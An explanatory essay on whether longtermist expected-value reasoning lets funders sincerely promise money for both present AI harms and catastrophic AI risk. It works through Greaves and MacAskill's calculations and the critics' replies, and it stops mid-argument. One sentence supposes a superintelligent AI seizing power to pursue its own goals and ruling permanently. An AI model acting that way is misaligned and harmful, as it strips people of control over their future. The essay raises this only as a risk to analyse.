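# Longtermist expected-value reasoning and the promise to fund work on both present and catastrophic AI harms

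## The promise to address both kinds of AI harm

Artificial intelligence systems already harm people. Employers use them to screen job applicants in discriminatory ways, police forces use them for surveillance, criminals use them for fraud, and the companies that build them rely on badly paid workers to label data. Many AI researchers also fear that more capable systems could escape human control or help someone kill huge numbers of people, possibly leading to human extinction. People who work on these catastrophic risks often say that the world can and should deal with present harms too. An *address-both pledge* is a statement of this kind, in which a funder or researcher says that present harms and catastrophic AI risk both deserve resources and can both get them.

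Critics doubt the promise to address both kinds of harm. Some of their doubt is ordinary suspicion of rich technology companies, but philosophers are interested in an objection based on the number of people who could be affected. Much of the philanthropic money for work on AI catastrophe comes from donors with roots in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can. Some of those donors also want to help future people, of whom there could be trillions. Critics argue that these donors have to treat the people AI harms today as negligible, whatever they say in public.

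### Who makes the pledge

The best-known version dates from 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single sentence calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wrote the same day that nothing in the sentence stopped society from also addressing algorithmic bias or misinformation. Fung (2023), in *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of ‘extinction’ risk* for CNN, quotes his tweet: "Societies can manage multiple risks at once; it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" Hendrycks added that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to address only those harms.

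The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains a vaguer form of the promise. It calls addressing the harms people already feel "crucial" but names nobody to do it beyond a general "we", whereas it names the AI industry and governments as the ones who should address the threat to human existence.

Newer versions of the promise come from people with quite different commitments. In a 2025 University of Zurich announcement, the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi said that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'" and that people need to appreciate immediate and future challenges together. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), who are critics of longtermism, say something similar in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They say that their organisation takes both current and long-term risks seriously,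 but they spend most of the paper arguing that longtermists cannot do the same.

A funder can also make the promise through its budget. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, funds AI safety research on a large scale and also funds global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced on 30 November that Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation Good Ventures would bring their support for the charities and programmes recommended by the evaluator GiveWell to $4.5 billion over three years. That is a commitment to people alive now, but it does not concern AI.

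### Who rejects it, and what they stand to lose

The oldest complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from everything else. When the 2023 statement came out, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker said it distracted the public and regulators from exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) makes much the same complaint about a new round of warnings from company heads. Lennard thought the timing suspicious because the warnings arrived just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

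Other critics object to the order of priorities. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accept that extreme risks belong in the conversation but deny that they should dominate it. They argue that other AI risks are as important and more urgent, and that people can start reducing them now without waiting for an unpredictable scientific advance. They also ask why anyone should trust a society to handle future AI if it will not do the hard work on the AI it already has. Their position is close to the promise to address both kinds of harm, but they give more weight to present harms, while longtermists give more to catastrophic ones.

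Attention is at stake in this dispute. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. His resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Regulators have less attention to give than the public has. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2024) published a warning that longtermists would rather discuss hypothetical extinction than regulate the systems that public offices, hospitals and employers use today, and that they want the opposite of the European Union's AI Act. Loi and colleagues point to an Open Philanthropy fellowship programme that placed Max Katz with US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of access, but not of how anyone used it or which harms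 got less attention as a result.

The evidence on public attention is better, and it goes against the critics. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed survey participants apocalyptic warnings about AI and found that concern about present threats persisted. Hoes gave the sample as 10,800 people and reported that they consistently ranked bias, misinformation and job loss above extinction. People who worry about catastrophe soon welcomed the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cited the study as showing that the distraction claim is false. That seems a fair reading for the general public, but a survey of the public doesn't measure how a regulator divides its staff or how a foundation divides its grants.

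A funder can care about both kinds of AI harm but has to divide its money between them. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe a standing complaint among researchers on present harms that the safety side has drawn away funding, students and positions of influence. They also report that some people on the safety side deny this imbalance exists, and that the two sides disagree about how far resources are zero-sum. The sums may soon be much larger. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and nonprofits of many kinds are preparing for the windfall.

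The blogger Scott Alexander has long argued that work on present AI harms and work on catastrophic ones barely compete. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the idea that companies warn of extinction to draw press attention away from plagiarism and water use. An earlier post, *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, observes that nobody tells campaigners against nuclear war to worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead, and argues that AI funding shouldn't be an exception. Funding for work on catastrophic AI harms comes from bodies like the Long-Term Future Fund and individuals like Elon Musk. If the fund gave up on AI, it would probably move to pandemics or nuclear war, and Alexander sees no reason why either donor would turn to near-term AI projects.

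This is quite a good reply to "you are taking our money", but it is awkward for anyone defending the pledge, because on Alexander's account these funders would not have paid for work on present AI harms anyway.

### Expected value, existential risk and longtermism

The arithmetic behind the dispute is a calculation of *expected value*, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome of a choice by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a homeowner is deciding whether to pay $100 to have a chimney swept. If the chimney stays dirty, there is a 1 in 10 chance of smoke damage costing $500 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that destroys a $300,000 house. The expected loss from the smoke is 0.1 × $500 = $50, and the expected loss from the fire is 0.001 × $300,000 = $300. The total is $350, so sweeping is well worth $100 if it removes both dangers.

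The fire is a hundred times less likely than the smoke damage, yet it accounts for $300 of the $350. A rare outcome can dominate the sum if the stakes are high enough. Most people find this reasoning sensible when applied to a chimney, but it becomes a problem when the whole human future is at stake.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, by Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, quotes him on outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life from Earth or "permanently or drastically curtail its potential". A permanent worldwide dictatorship could qualify without killing everyone, while a war that killed a billion people might not if the survivors rebuilt. The 2023 statement covered only extinction.

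*Longtermism* is the view that making the far future go well should be a particular concern today. Someone can accept this and still care a good deal about malaria or a welfare office's faulty software. *Strong longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's most important decisions, which leaves much less room for other concerns.

Critics tend to use "longtermism" to mean the strong view. Loi and colleagues define it as the idea that far-future effects should dominate present concerns, so that a change in the probability of extinction outweighs building a hospital. The CEPS definition makes the long-term future "the absolute priority" for policymakers. Neither definition fits someone who thinks only that future people matter. Loi and colleagues agree that they do, but object to the expected-value calculation.

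Fear of AI catastrophe also does not require longtermism of either kind. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. If Hubinger is right, most people now alive are in danger, and someone who gave no weight to unborn generations would still have ample reason to act. The critics' arithmetic applies to funders who count those generations and let that count decide where their money goes.

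### Three things the pledge can mean

"We can address both" may be a claim about society, a promise about a budget, or a statement of what someone cares about. Much of the disagreement comes from people who take the phrase in one sense and respond to it in another.

Hendrycks's tweet has "societies" as its subject and amounts to a *society pledge*: governments, companies and foundations should between them pay for work on both problems. A person can say this sincerely while spending nothing on present harms, just as a heart surgeon can want the hospital to have a good cancer ward without treating any cancer. The objection that the Center for AI Safety does too little about algorithmic bias therefore doesn't refute the tweet. A critic would have to show that society can't do both, or that work on one problem gets in the way of work on the other.

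A *funder pledge* is more demanding. A particular foundation or donor promises to pay for work on both kinds of harm from its own budget, where each dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. Anyone can check this promise against the funder's list of grants. The critics' arithmetic applies most directly to this pledge, because a funder with a budget has to rank its options somehow and can't defend itself by pointing out that societies manage many risks at once. If Alexander's account of AI funding is correct, it supports the society pledge and counts against the funder pledge for the donors it describes.

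The last version of the promise is the *personal pledge*, in which someone says only that they care about both kinds of harm. Outsiders can hardly test this, and spending is a poor guide to it, since people care about many things they never pay for. AlgorithmWatch, for example, affirms in its position paper that long-term risks are serious and, a few lines later, describes its work as focused on current and immediate challenges. This looks sincere. If it is, caring about both problems while working on only one isn't proof of bad faith in safety researchers either.

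### Present AI harms and present suffering

*Present AI harms* are harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and exploited labour. "Present" is better than the more common "near-term" because, as Bristow and colleagues note, bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, while a loss of control over AI could do serious damage within a decade. *Present suffering* is the much wider class of harms to people alive now, including malaria and poverty, and most of it has nothing to do with AI.

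A funder can give generously to relieve present suffering and give nothing to address present AI harms. *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), an October update to supporters of the Against Malaria Foundation, reported that Coefficient Giving's largest grant yet to the foundation was paying for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Nets save lives, but they don't help an applicant whom a hiring program has rejected because of her surname, so a funder who had pledged to address both kinds of AI harm could not cite them as proof of keeping the pledge.

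Grants for malaria nets are still relevant to the critics' calculation. If trillions of future lives make present people negligible, that is true whether malaria or an algorithm harms them, and a funder who fully accepted this reasoning would not buy nets either. Malaria grants are therefore evidence about whether a funder lets the far future override everything else, but only grants for work on harms such as discrimination and surveillance are evidence about the AI pledge.

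### The charge and the replies

Critics argue that a longtermist funder's promise to address both kinds of AI harm cannot be sincere. If the funder chooses by expected value and counts trillions of possible future lives, they say, it must rank present harms as negligible compared with even a small reduction in existential risk.

Loi and colleagues argue that longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important "without abandoning" their core quantitative method. Showing that longtermists are insincere when they promise to address both kinds of harm would require a separate argument.

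Defenders of the pledge have three main replies. The first is *moral uncertainty*, or uncertainty about which moral theory is right. A funder who isn't sure that expected value over all future lives is the correct standard may set aside some money for causes that other standards favor. The second is *neglectedness*, or how little others already spend on a problem. Each further dollar usually does less good as a cause receives more money, so the next dollar may do the most good in a cause that ranked lower at the start. The third is *portfolio reasoning*, which means judging all the grants together, as an investor judges a set of holdings, instead of asking whether each grant beats every other.

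## How expected-value reasoning makes present benefits look small

The argument for putting the far future first began with a count of the people who might live in it. In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should above all raise the chance that humanity settles space, because an enormous number of people could live there. Ten years later, his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* showed that the argument works without space travel. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, that makes at least 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, therefore has an expected value of 10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁸, or 100 million lives. Bostrom warned against frittering altruism away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and by these numbers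 nearly all ordinary charity is suboptimal. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) started from broader moral assumptions and reached a similar conclusion, that the general course of our descendants' development over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years matters most.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, make this calculation more carefully. They estimate the most good that $100 can do within roughly the next hundred years, then look for at least one way of spending $100 that does much more good after that. They assume that the value of a choice is its expected value, that the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it, and that welfare counts the same whenever it occurs. They think the argument would survive without the assumption about total welfare, but concede that it would fail if future welfare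 were discounted at even a modest annual rate merely for coming later. At a discount of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for less than 1/20,000 as much as a life today.

### The benchmark for helping people now

Greaves and MacAskill use bednets as their benchmark for near-term benefits. GiveWell estimated in 2020 that insecticide-treated nets save a life in malarial regions for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a rough upper limit on what money can do in the short term. They can't prove that nothing does better, but they point out that Open Philanthropy tried hard to find a better way of helping people in the short term and struggled. They leave out work on factory farming, which might do more good per dollar, because including it would require comparing the welfare of different species.

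The $4,000 figure is six years old, but the argument depends little on it. If saving a life now costs $8,000, every ratio below doubles. If it cost only $400, every ratio would fall to a tenth of its size, which would make little difference to a number with thirteen zeros.

The benchmark also leaves out any effect bednets have on the far future. A child who survives malaria may have descendants for thousands of years, and a healthier country may govern itself better. Greaves and MacAskill accept that bednets could be the best way to help the far future as well as the present, but they think this unlikely and call it, in a borrowed phrase, a "surprising and suspicious convergence".

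Greaves and MacAskill give no figure for work on present AI harms. If malaria nets are close to the best way to spend money on people now, an audit of discriminatory hiring software is at best about as good per dollar, and probably a good deal worse. A funder that ranked causes by good done per dollar would buy nets before paying for the audit, even if it gave no weight to people not yet born. The ratios below therefore understate how far work on present AI harms falls behind in such a ranking.

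### Counting people who do not exist yet

Estimates of how many people will ever live depend mostly on how long humanity lasts and whether it leaves Earth. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has about 200,000 years left, while Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry. In the smallest, ten billion people per century live on Earth for 10,000 centuries, for a total of 10¹⁴ lives. The total is 10²⁷ if humanity spreads through the Solar System and 10³⁶ if it settles the Milky Way. If conscious software is possible and counts morally as people do, it could raise the Milky Way figure to 10⁴⁵.

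Nobody knows how likely these scenarios are, but they differ so much in size that the largest one a person gives any real probability accounts for nearly all of the expected total. If a funder thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way, that possibility alone contributes 10³⁶ ÷ 10⁴ = 10³² expected lives. If the funder then switches from believing that humanity will otherwise die out next year to believing that it will otherwise stay on Earth for a million years, the total rises by about 10¹⁴ lives, which is a billionth of a billionth of 10³².

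Ordinary pessimism doesn't shrink the total much either. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. A sceptic would have to put the chance of settling the Milky Way below one in a trillion to bring its contribution under 10²⁴. Greaves and MacAskill consider such confidence unreasonable. They ask readers to compare how surprised they would be to learn that civilisation had spread across many solar systems with how surprised they would be to win a lottery.

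The chimney fire in the earlier example dominated its sum in the same way, but insurers have records of chimney fires. Greaves and MacAskill sympathise with readers who distrust a total that depends on tiny probabilities of speculative futures, and they run the calculation with three different estimates of the expected number of future people:

- Their main estimate is 10²⁴. They believe that any reasonable estimate would be substantially higher.
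- Their low estimate is 10¹⁸. A person would arrive at it by giving a one-in-a-billion chance to settlement of the Solar System and no chance to digital minds or anything bigger.
- Their restricted estimate is 10¹⁴, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that digital minds never exist.

### From a small change in risk to a trillion lives

A vast future matters to a funder's decision only if the funder can affect it. The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict, and Greaves and MacAskill accept this for many decisions. They look for exceptions in *persistent states*, which are conditions, such as human extinction, in which the world tends to remain once it has entered them. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) compares the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green until it drops into a hole and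 stays there.

Permanent rule by a superintelligent AI could be another such catastrophe. The AI might seize power to pursue its own goals, or a dictator might build it to preserve his ideology after his death. In either case, it could copy itself indefinitely, and many people or conscious machines might go on living under it. So this catastrophe would be terrible even to someone who doesn't think it is a loss if future people are never born.

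Greaves and MacAskill report that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at between 1% and 10%. For their own calculation they use 0.1% over the coming century, which they regard as highly conservative. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The rest is multiplication and division:

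1. The $1 billion reduces the risk by 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.
2. There are ten million lots of $100 in $1 billion, so each $100 reduces the risk by 1 in 10¹².
3. With 10²⁴ expected future lives, that reduction is worth 10¹² lives, or one trillion. With 10¹⁸ it is worth one million, and with 10¹⁴ it is worth 100.
4. Bednets save 0.025 lives for the same money. Dividing by 0.025 gives ratios of 4 × 10¹³, 4 × 10⁷ and 4,000.

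The result of the last step is the *benefit ratio*, R: the expected benefit per dollar of the best catastrophe-reducing option divided by that of the best option for people now. (Greaves and MacAskill use "benefit ratio" as the name of their claim that this number is large.)

Greaves and MacAskill make similar estimates for asteroids and pandemics. By 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million and found nearly all near-Earth asteroids at least 10 kilometres across. Finding the rest would cost at most another $1.2 billion and, according to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, would lower the risk of extinction over the next hundred years by 1 in 300 billion. For pandemics, they start from a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction over a century and suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by a hundredth. The table gives the expected lives saved per $100 in each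 case, with the ratio to bednets in brackets.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion (4 × 10¹³) | 1 million (4 × 10⁷) | 100 (4,000) |
| Spaceguard Survey up to 2012 | 500 million (2 × 10¹⁰) | 500 (20,000) | 0.05 (2) |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million (8 × 10⁹) | 200 (8,000) | 0.02 (0.8) |
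| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 (1.2 × 10⁷) | 0.3 (12) | 0.00003 (0.0012) |
| Bednets | 0.025 (1) | 0.025 (1) | 0.025 (1) |

Assuming 10¹⁴ future people, the pandemic spending and the search for the remaining asteroids both do less expected good per dollar than bednets. The Spaceguard Survey does twice as much as bednets, but NASA has already completed it. For anyone who excludes space settlement and digital minds, the case for prioritizing the far future therefore depends on AI alone.

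The AI figures also have the least evidence behind them. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often they hit the Earth, but Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They list cost-effectiveness estimates among the weakest points in their argument, along with our ignorance of the far future and the reliance on tiny probabilities. They also show that the AI result would reverse if the future held only 10¹⁴ people, the chance of catastrophe were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that chance. Under those assumptions, $100 would save 0.001 lives, a twenty-fifth of what bednets achieve. They call this combination unreasonable but accept that the matter is contentious.

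On the other hand, AI safety can beat bednets without an astronomically large future population. If $100 reduces the risk by 1 in 10¹², it saves as many lives as bednets once the future holds 25 billion people, or 250 years' worth at ten billion a century. If a funder counts only the roughly eight billion people alive today, and the catastrophe would kill everyone, $100 saves 0.008 lives, about a third of what bednets save. But if the chance of catastrophe is 10% instead of 0.1%, and the same spending still removes the same fraction of it, $100 saves 0.8 lives, or 32 times as many as bednets. Counting unborn people raises the ratio to trillions, but a funder who thinks catastrophe is this likely can put AI safety first without counting them.

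Greaves and colleagues give general readers a comparison based on the smallest of the three populations. They say that £10,000 given to AI work can do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, whereas the best short-term charities for people would save about four. That ratio of 2,500 is far smaller than 4 × 10¹³, but a donor who gives wherever money does the most good would make the same choice at either figure.

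The calculation concerns a society spending billions, but Greaves and MacAskill believe it applies in much the same way to individuals. Their example is Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 to give. Organisations that work on these risks accept donations of any size, so she can buy a proportionally smaller reduction in risk, just as she could buy proportionally fewer nets. If the reasoning holds for Shivani, it should also hold for a foundation.

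### What strong longtermism claims

Greaves and MacAskill call their main conclusion *axiological strong longtermism*. "Axiological" means that it concerns how good people's options are, and they argue separately about what people have a duty to do. The thesis makes two claims about the most important decisions that people face today:

- "Every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future."
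- Any such option brings "much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future".

The far future here starts a surprisingly long time from now, such as a hundred years. An option is near-best if its expected benefit, given what people know when they choose, is almost as large as that of the best option. Greaves and MacAskill focus on decisions about which career to pursue and how to spend money that could go to any cause.

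The thesis concerns near-best options, so it allows some spending on people alive now. If each $100 does the same amount of good however much a funder has already given, a foundation that put 95% of its budget into AI safety and 5% into bednets would still achieve about 95% of the maximum benefit, which might well count as near-best. But the calculation gives the foundation no reason to spend that 5% on nets. On the main estimate, each dollar it moves from AI safety to bednets loses 4 × 10¹³ times as much expected good as it gains.

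Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the benefits available in the near future are "small in any absolute sense". They claim that the benefits available for the far future are many times larger. The calculation doesn't change how much good a bednet does when it saves a child, so a critic who accuses longtermists of thinking malaria deaths trivial has misread them. But a funder with a fixed budget has to choose between two uses of the same dollar, and the size of the benefit from bednets matters to that choice only in comparison with the alternative.

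### The "tie-breakers" passage and later versions

Greaves and MacAskill had been blunter in a September 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They wrote that people evaluating actions can in the first instance often "simply ignore" the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers". On this view, preventing malaria or wrongful arrests would help to decide between two grants only if the grants were about equally good for the far future.

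They supported the claim with a simple formula. Let t be the length of the near future and T the length of the whole future. If two actions differ in expected value by an average of ΔS per year in the near future and ΔL per year afterwards, the total difference between them is

t × ΔS + (T − t) × ΔL.

Greaves and MacAskill supposed that civilisation has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, which gives an expected future of ten million years, 100,000 times as long as the next century. An action's long-run benefits therefore outweigh its benefits over the next century if its average yearly benefit in the long run is more than about a hundred-thousandth of its average yearly benefit over the next century. They called this threshold "a very low bar".

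The 2020 blog post *against longtermism* describes strong longtermism as the philosophy that one *should* simply ignore consequences on a timescale of 100 to 1,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill had written in their draft that one *can often* do so "in the first instance", to narrow down the options. The summary overstates their claim, though the mistake is understandable.

The 2021 paper omits both the advice to ignore the first century and the remark about tie-breakers. Greaves and MacAskill also narrowed the thesis from "a wide class of decision situations" in 2019 to only the most important ones. But they still say that, if the thesis is true, a funder can pick out the near-best options by starting with far-future effects alone, which amounts to the same advice. In their piece for general readers from the same year, Greaves and colleagues say that short-term effects matter "primarily as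 mediators of long-term effects", which is nearly as dismissive as calling them tie-breakers. It suggests that the main reason to save a child from malaria is how her survival will benefit people more than a century from now.

The argument has since become a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press book edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad that includes both supporters and critics of longtermism. Its central claim has not changed. In another chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney quote a 2023 version in which impact on the far future is still "the most important feature of our actions today", the same words as in 2021. They say the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, which covers a small set of risks and choices, and leave open whether a more expansive form is true. Even the minimal form poses a problem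 for a grantmaker, because deciding which cause to fund is the standard example of a choice it covers.

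## From a ranking of causes to a charge of insincerity

A funder can accept Greaves and MacAskill's ranking of causes without lying. To support a charge of insincerity, a critic has to show that someone who accepts the ranking cannot honestly promise money to a cause near the bottom. Most critics make only part of this argument.

### What the critics say

AlgorithmWatch's position paper makes this argument most clearly. Loi and colleagues grant that work on making today's AI accountable and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They think this breaks down when longtermists put existential risks in a higher category than present harms. They blame this on expected-value calculations that run across endless future generations, cost-benefit analysis with no place for human rights, decision theory that hides how speculative its inputs are, and the wealth of the people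 who promote the long-term view. They write that the two outlooks stay at odds because "one framework is designed to override the other". In their view, once a calculation includes even a 1% chance of affecting countless generations, the human rights of people now alive "can be dismissed as unimportant by comparison".

This is a complaint about a method, and Loi and colleagues don't call longtermists liars.

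Émile Torres, a historian of ideas and a prominent critic of longtermism, judges this expected-value reasoning more harshly. In the Current Affairs interview *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres says that on the longtermist view the suffering of people today "matters only insofar as" relieving it improves the very far future. Torres warns that the sheer size of the future "will trump contemporary problems in every circumstance". But Torres also says that a number of longtermists give money to relieve global poverty and care about some shorter-term issues.

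In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) complains that longtermists let the number of future people "drown out current moral problems". Crary also argues that people who measure well-being from an abstract, impartial standpoint will miss injustices such as racism, because recognising them requires knowing the history and institutions behind them. This second objection does not depend on how many future people there are. If Crary is right, a funder who measures well-being this way would misjudge the harm of a biased police algorithm even if humanity had only a century left.

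Crary's more recent criticism is partly about motives. In an April talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) describes longtermism as the main ideological instrument of "reputation-laundering on an unprecedented scale" by AI companies. Crary says that people who fear extinction use "AI safety" to mean protection from a hypothetical rogue machine, which leaves out privacy, bias, exploited workers and energy use. In a 2024 paper on the race to build AI with human-level abilities, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres similarly argue that the movement behind this race harms marginalised groups while using the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

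In *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, the media scholar Kessler (2024) writes that longtermism "not only justifies but requires" a shift of resources by the powerful away from people who are already disadvantaged.

Crary, Gebru and Torres come close to alleging bad faith, but they base this on who profits from talk of the far future, and their argument would be just as strong or weak if the future held few people. The critics who argue from the numbers conclude that longtermism conflicts with taking present harms seriously, which is not a charge of insincerity. To test whether the arithmetic alone can show that a funder is insincere, we have to assemble the argument from its parts.

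### The argument in five steps

1. The funder chooses the plan with the highest expected value, and it counts future lives equally with present ones.
2. The benefit ratio R is astronomical, so a dollar spent on preventing catastrophe does vastly more expected good than a dollar spent on people now.
3. Returns are roughly constant over the funder's budget, so its last dollar does about as much good as its first.
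4. The best plan is therefore an *all-in allocation*, which gives the whole budget to the single option with the highest return per dollar.
5. If the funder promises to pay for work on both kinds of AI harm, the promise is therefore false, or the funder does not mean it.

The all-in allocation does follow from the three premises before it. Suppose a foundation has $12 million. Bednets save one life for every $4,000, and AI safety work saves one expected life for every $3,000, so R is only 4/3. The foundation saves 3,000 lives if it spends everything on nets, 3,500 if it splits the money equally (1,500 + 2,000), and 4,000 if it spends everything on AI safety. Every dollar it moves from nets to safety raises the total, so it should move them all.

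The general case is no harder. Let B be the budget, x the amount that goes to preventing catastrophe, and b the good that a dollar does for people now. The total good is

R × b × x + b × (B − x) = b × B + b × (R − 1) × x.

If R is greater than 1, every extra dollar in x raises the total, so the funder does best by setting x equal to B. If R is less than 1, the funder should put nothing into preventing catastrophe. Splitting the money is as good as any other choice only if R is exactly 1.

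So a critic needs only a slight advantage, not trillions of future people, to conclude that the foundation should spend everything on safety. The trillions make that conclusion hard to overturn. If the best safety projects ran out after a few million dollars, a ratio of 4/3 could soon drop below 1, and the foundation should then start buying nets. A ratio of 4 × 10¹³ could fall a billionfold without changing the plan.

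### Landsburg's small donor

The same reasoning appears in debates about ordinary charity. In *Giving your all*, an article for Slate, Landsburg (1997) considered a donor who gives $100 to the anti-poverty charity CARE and then thinks of giving another $100 to the American Cancer Society. He argued that the donor, having judged CARE the better use of the first $100, should give it the second $100 too, because the first gift has hardly reduced the number of hungry children. Even a donor who is unsure which charity is better, he argued, should act on their best guess both times rather than split the money.

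*The one charity theorem*, a short proof posted online, makes the mathematics explicit. If the total good depends smoothly on how much each charity receives, the relationship is almost linear for a small enough donation. The donor therefore does best by giving everything to the charity where the next dollar adds most, unless two charities tie.

The proof depends on the sum being small. Econlib (2008) says that unless donors are both extremely wealthy and extremely generous, their gifts "won't change the most important cause in the world into the second most important". A schoolteacher with $100 is within that limit, but a foundation with billions may not be. *Philanthropic diversification* makes the same exception for very large gifts and for gifts to very small charities, where returns diminish enough that the favoured option is no longer the best.

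Greaves and MacAskill don't fully accept the premise of constant returns either. They assume that the benefits of the best short-term programmes grow in proportion to spending, but elsewhere in the paper they say returns probably diminish "fairly strongly", in work on the far future as in other fields. It is therefore inaccurate to attribute the premise to longtermists in general, since two of their leading philosophers doubt it.

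Felix Salmon raised another objection in *On giving to charity*, soon after reading Landsburg's article. He pointed out that Landsburg had treated the donor's total giving as fixed. If a cancer appeal persuades someone to give $100 that they would otherwise have spent on a new coat, CARE loses nothing. This objection applies to a donor who is still deciding how much to give, but not to a foundation that has already set its spending for the year.

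### Ranking a cause low

A funder can put every dollar into preventing catastrophe without thinking present harms are trivial, just as a dispatcher can send the only ambulance to a heart attack without thinking a broken leg is trivial.

Critics sometimes treat a low ranking as contempt. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) opens with a "perplexing" remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk. Tallinn had said that climate change won't be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". But he was talking about whether climate change could end or permanently cripple civilisation, and Torres agreed in the later Current Affairs interview that it probably couldn't. Similarly, Crary says that people who fear extinction often try to block other kinds of AI regulation, and quotes a remark that concerns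 such as racial justice are not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. Someone who believes this has ranked two problems, but it would take other evidence to show that they opposed a rule against discrimination.

Torres's claim that longtermists value present people only as a means has better evidence. Beckstead wrote in 2013 that saving a life in a rich country now seemed "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more. Kessler quotes the passage, which is as uncomfortable as critics say. Beckstead was comparing the long-run effects of saving different people, not how much their lives are worth to them. Still, a foundation that chose its grants by those effects alone would have a reason to stop buying bednets for the Congo.

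The ambulance comparison also has a weakness. The hospital will send the ambulance for the broken leg once it returns, but under an all-in allocation the lower-ranked cause never gets funded, because every further dollar also goes to the top-ranked one. This hardly matters for someone who has made only a personal pledge, but a funder who has promised money and intends to follow an all-in plan cannot answer the charge of insincerity by saying that it thinks discrimination is important.

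Loi and colleagues themselves offer one more reason a longtermist might pay for work on present harms. They argue that human rights violations can erode democracy, that weak democracies fail to coordinate, and that societies then fail to deal with existential threats. They consider this as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, although they admit that it would take empirical research to show how far longtermists neglect such chains. If they are right, a funder could pay to fight AI surveillance as a way of protecting the far future. It would keep its promise without giving up expected-value reasoning, though Torres would dislike its reason for funding the work.

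### "I am not a consequentialist"

A funder's obvious reply is that it doesn't maximise anything. *Consequentialism* is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Most people reject it and think a person may sometimes do less than the best. If so, a foundation could agree that AI safety does the most good per dollar and still feel free to pay for an audit of hiring software.

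Greaves and MacAskill try to close this exit with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. It uses two ideas from non-consequentialist ethics. A *side-constraint* is a prohibition, such as the one on torture, that good results don't ordinarily lift. A *prerogative* is a permission to favour one's own interests or family over the general good. In outline, the argument runs:

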